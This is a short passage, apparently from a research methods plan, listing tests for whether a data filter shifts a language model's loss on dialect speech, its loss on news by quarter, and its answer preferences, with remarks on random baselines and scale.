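3. **Dialect.** Measure loss on transcripts of African American speech and on transcripts of other American speech. A filter that lowers the second more than the first is widening the gap.
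4. **Dated knowledge.** Measure loss on news articles by quarter.
5. **Preferences.** Ask questions with many possible answers, such as favourite colours, political positions and attitudes to obeying instructions, and compare each answer's probability with the random baseline. If an answer rises from 3 to 6 per cent, its log-probability gain is ln 2, or 0.69. The three baseline seeds show how large such gains can be by chance.

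Adding perplexity correlations would take three more models. If a test shows a shift, the researchers should repeat the test with larger models, since the effect could grow or shrink with scale. If the test shows no shift, they can rule out only shifts larger than the study could detect.
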